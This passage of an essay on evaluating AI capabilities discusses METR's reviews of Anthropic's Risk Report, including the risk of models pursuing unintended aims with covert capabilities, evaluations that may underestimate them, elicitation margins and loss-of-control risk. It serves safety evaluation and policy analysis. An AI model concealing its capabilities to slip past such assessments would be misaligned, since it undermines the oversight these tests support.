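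Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they have started to test it. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. That result applies only to the agents and scaffolds they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with better models and scaffolds.

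### A low-risk judgment that depends on limited ability

The direction of the error matters a lot when an evaluator judges a model safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its first claim is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Later claims concern their alignment and the safeguards around them.

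Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

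Their reasoning is sound in that a model that can't carry out a catastrophe poses little risk of one, however badly aligned it is. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on an estimate of capability. If the tests overestimated the models, the risk was even lower than METR thought, but if the tests underestimated them, little else supported the conclusion. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation of its argument that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The conclusion also becomes weaker with each more capable model.

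Two weeks later, METR published an assessment of another danger, that AI could automate research and development (R&D). METR had much more access for this assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

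METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a good example of how to handle a bad measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. According to the review, the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

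METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the survey had been the only evidence. But its own tests indicated that the model was incapable of R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, even though it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lack of public reports was useful evidence because people had been using the model for about three months by then, but nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

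### What poor measurement does to an estimate

Weak evaluations alone don't show whether AI systems are more or less capable than measured, though people often conclude one or the other. If a bathroom scale gives a different weight every time you step on it, you should be less sure of your weight, but you have no reason to think you are heavier than the average reading. To know which way to correct, you need evidence that the scale errs in a particular direction, such as a reading of 3 kg with nobody on it.

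Poor measurement alone widens the range of plausible values for a model's ability. Raising or lowering the estimate requires evidence of bias, such as a score that rose when the model had a larger budget or fell when it couldn't look up answers. Any correction applies only to tests with the same fault.

Learning that a test is noisy can still move an estimate indirectly if there is other evidence, because that evidence then gets more weight. Suppose a test puts a model's time horizon at 4 hours, while the long-term trend suggests 8. If the two are equally reliable, our best estimate is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or about 5.7 hours. If we then learn that the test's margin of error is twice as wide as we thought, its weight falls from a half to a fifth, and the estimate rises to about 7 hours. But if the trend had suggested 2 hours, the same discovery would have lowered the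 estimate from 2.8 hours to 2.3.

Someone who argues that AI is better than it looks because the tests are bad may be reasoning well from a trend. They should then say they are relying on that trend and defend it, because bad tests alone don't show whether AI is better or worse than it looks. Likewise, a sceptic whose low estimate comes from a theory about what computers can't do should state and defend that theory.

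People who think the error can run either way draw the most modest conclusion, that evaluators should audit a test before correcting its scores. They can still use the scores in the meantime. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, identifies two obvious mistakes, "trusting the evaluations, and ignoring them". METR avoids both in its November update, where Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Both can be true because a trend can be steep enough to detect even as the error around each point grows.

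### The same belief and different decisions

Two people can hold the same belief about a model and still be right to act differently, because mistakes cost them different amounts. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. $C_M$ is the cost of missing the ability, and $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm. If a precaution prevents all of the harm, it pays when

$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_M + C_F}$$

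If missing the ability is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, precaution is justified once $p$, the probability that the model has the ability, exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Suppose a company is considering the same model for testing the security of its own servers. If a wasted purchase would cost it four times as much as a missed opportunity, it should buy only if $p$ is above 80%. Someone who puts $p$ at 30% should therefore favour safeguards and turn down the purchase.

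This also explains how bad tests can justify caution without any evidence of bias. Suppose our best estimate of a model's time horizon is 4 hours. A regulator thinks the model becomes dangerous above 16 hours, and a buyer needs at least 2. The probabilities below assume a bell-shaped error on a logarithmic scale:

| Standard error of the estimate | Chance that the horizon is above 16 hours | Chance that it is above 2 hours |
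|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 2.3% | 84% |
| Two doublings | 16% | 69% |

Both tests give a best estimate of 4 hours. With the better test, the regulator can leave the model alone and the buyer should buy it, but with the worse test, the regulator should act and the buyer should wait. A standard error of one doubling is not unusually large. The upper side of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of about that size.

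A safety researcher who says "treat the model as more capable than it looks" and a buyer who says "assume it will be less useful" can therefore both be giving good advice. They go wrong if they start to believe their adjusted estimates, because an estimate raised or lowered out of caution makes a poor forecast.

The 4.8% threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, which nobody can measure precisely. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. A false alarm may also do more harm than delaying a release. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They call this the evidence dilemma. The threshold rises if false alarms are more harmful, but a false alarm would have to be as bad as a missed danger for it to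 reach 50%.

### Margins and discounts without a limit

One objection to safety margins is that if every test a model fails is explained by saying that better elicitation would have succeeded, the claim that the model is dangerous becomes untestable and would justify restricting any model.

Claims of safety can have the same defect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra also says it is hard to put a confident limit on this risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more capable.

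The best reply to the objection is to set the margin from measured gains and to fix it before the test. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, 20 times as many tokens lengthened the best models' time horizons about sevenfold. A tester who measures a 2-hour horizon on the small budget could therefore plan for 14 hours. If the danger starts at 40 hours, the model is still below it. Anyone who still calls the model dangerous has to name another source of improvement and give evidence of its size. The margin can also be proved wrong, for example if a run on the large budget shows a horizon of 30 hours. For ordinary coding, where switching to a commercial scaffold gave METR no clear gain, the margin for a better scaffold could be close to zero.

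Such margins can be wrong in either direction. Newer models gain more from large budgets on hacking tasks, so a margin measured on last year's models may be too small. But researchers tend to look for gains where they expect to find them, so the published gains may be larger than those on a typical test. I would re-measure the margin separately for each generation of models and each type of task. Cotra wants outside evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. For a margin, that would mean publishing the score at every budget they tried, so that readers could check its size.

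A model's failure on a test should also be able to justify ending a precaution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it never passes. If the testers would find the ability half the time when it exists, a failure lowers the probability to 11%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold. If they would find it 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 2.4%, which is below the threshold, so the precaution is no longer justified. Anyone who claims that a failure can never lower the probability must believe that the testers would never find the ability even if it existed.

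Testers are more likely to find out what a model can do if they give themselves advantages that later users won't have. For instance, they can use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or briefly train the model on similar tasks. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure on a quick test with a basic prompt.

The same objection applies to sceptics who reject every positive result. They may attribute one success to leaked answers, dismiss the next because the test was narrow, and dismiss a third because there is no evidence from real use. Each of these complaints is sometimes right, but if a sceptic always finds another one, no achievement could show that they were wrong.

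Sceptics can also base their discount on measurements. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified found a gap between automated scores and merge rates, so a sceptic could reasonably cut a similar model's coding score by around 40% to estimate how much of its work a project could use. The study doesn't support cutting the score to zero. Sceptics can say in advance what would change their minds, such as maintainers accepting a newer model's patches as often as human ones without knowing which is which.

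Manheim criticises people who wrongly predicted that AI would not match humans at some task and then "continue to seek reasons to ignore growing capabilities". He is equally critical of those who predicted superhuman general intelligence by now and insist that current models prove them right. By this standard, Landgrebe and Smith did better than many other sceptics, because their failed prediction about unfamiliar material was specific enough to test.
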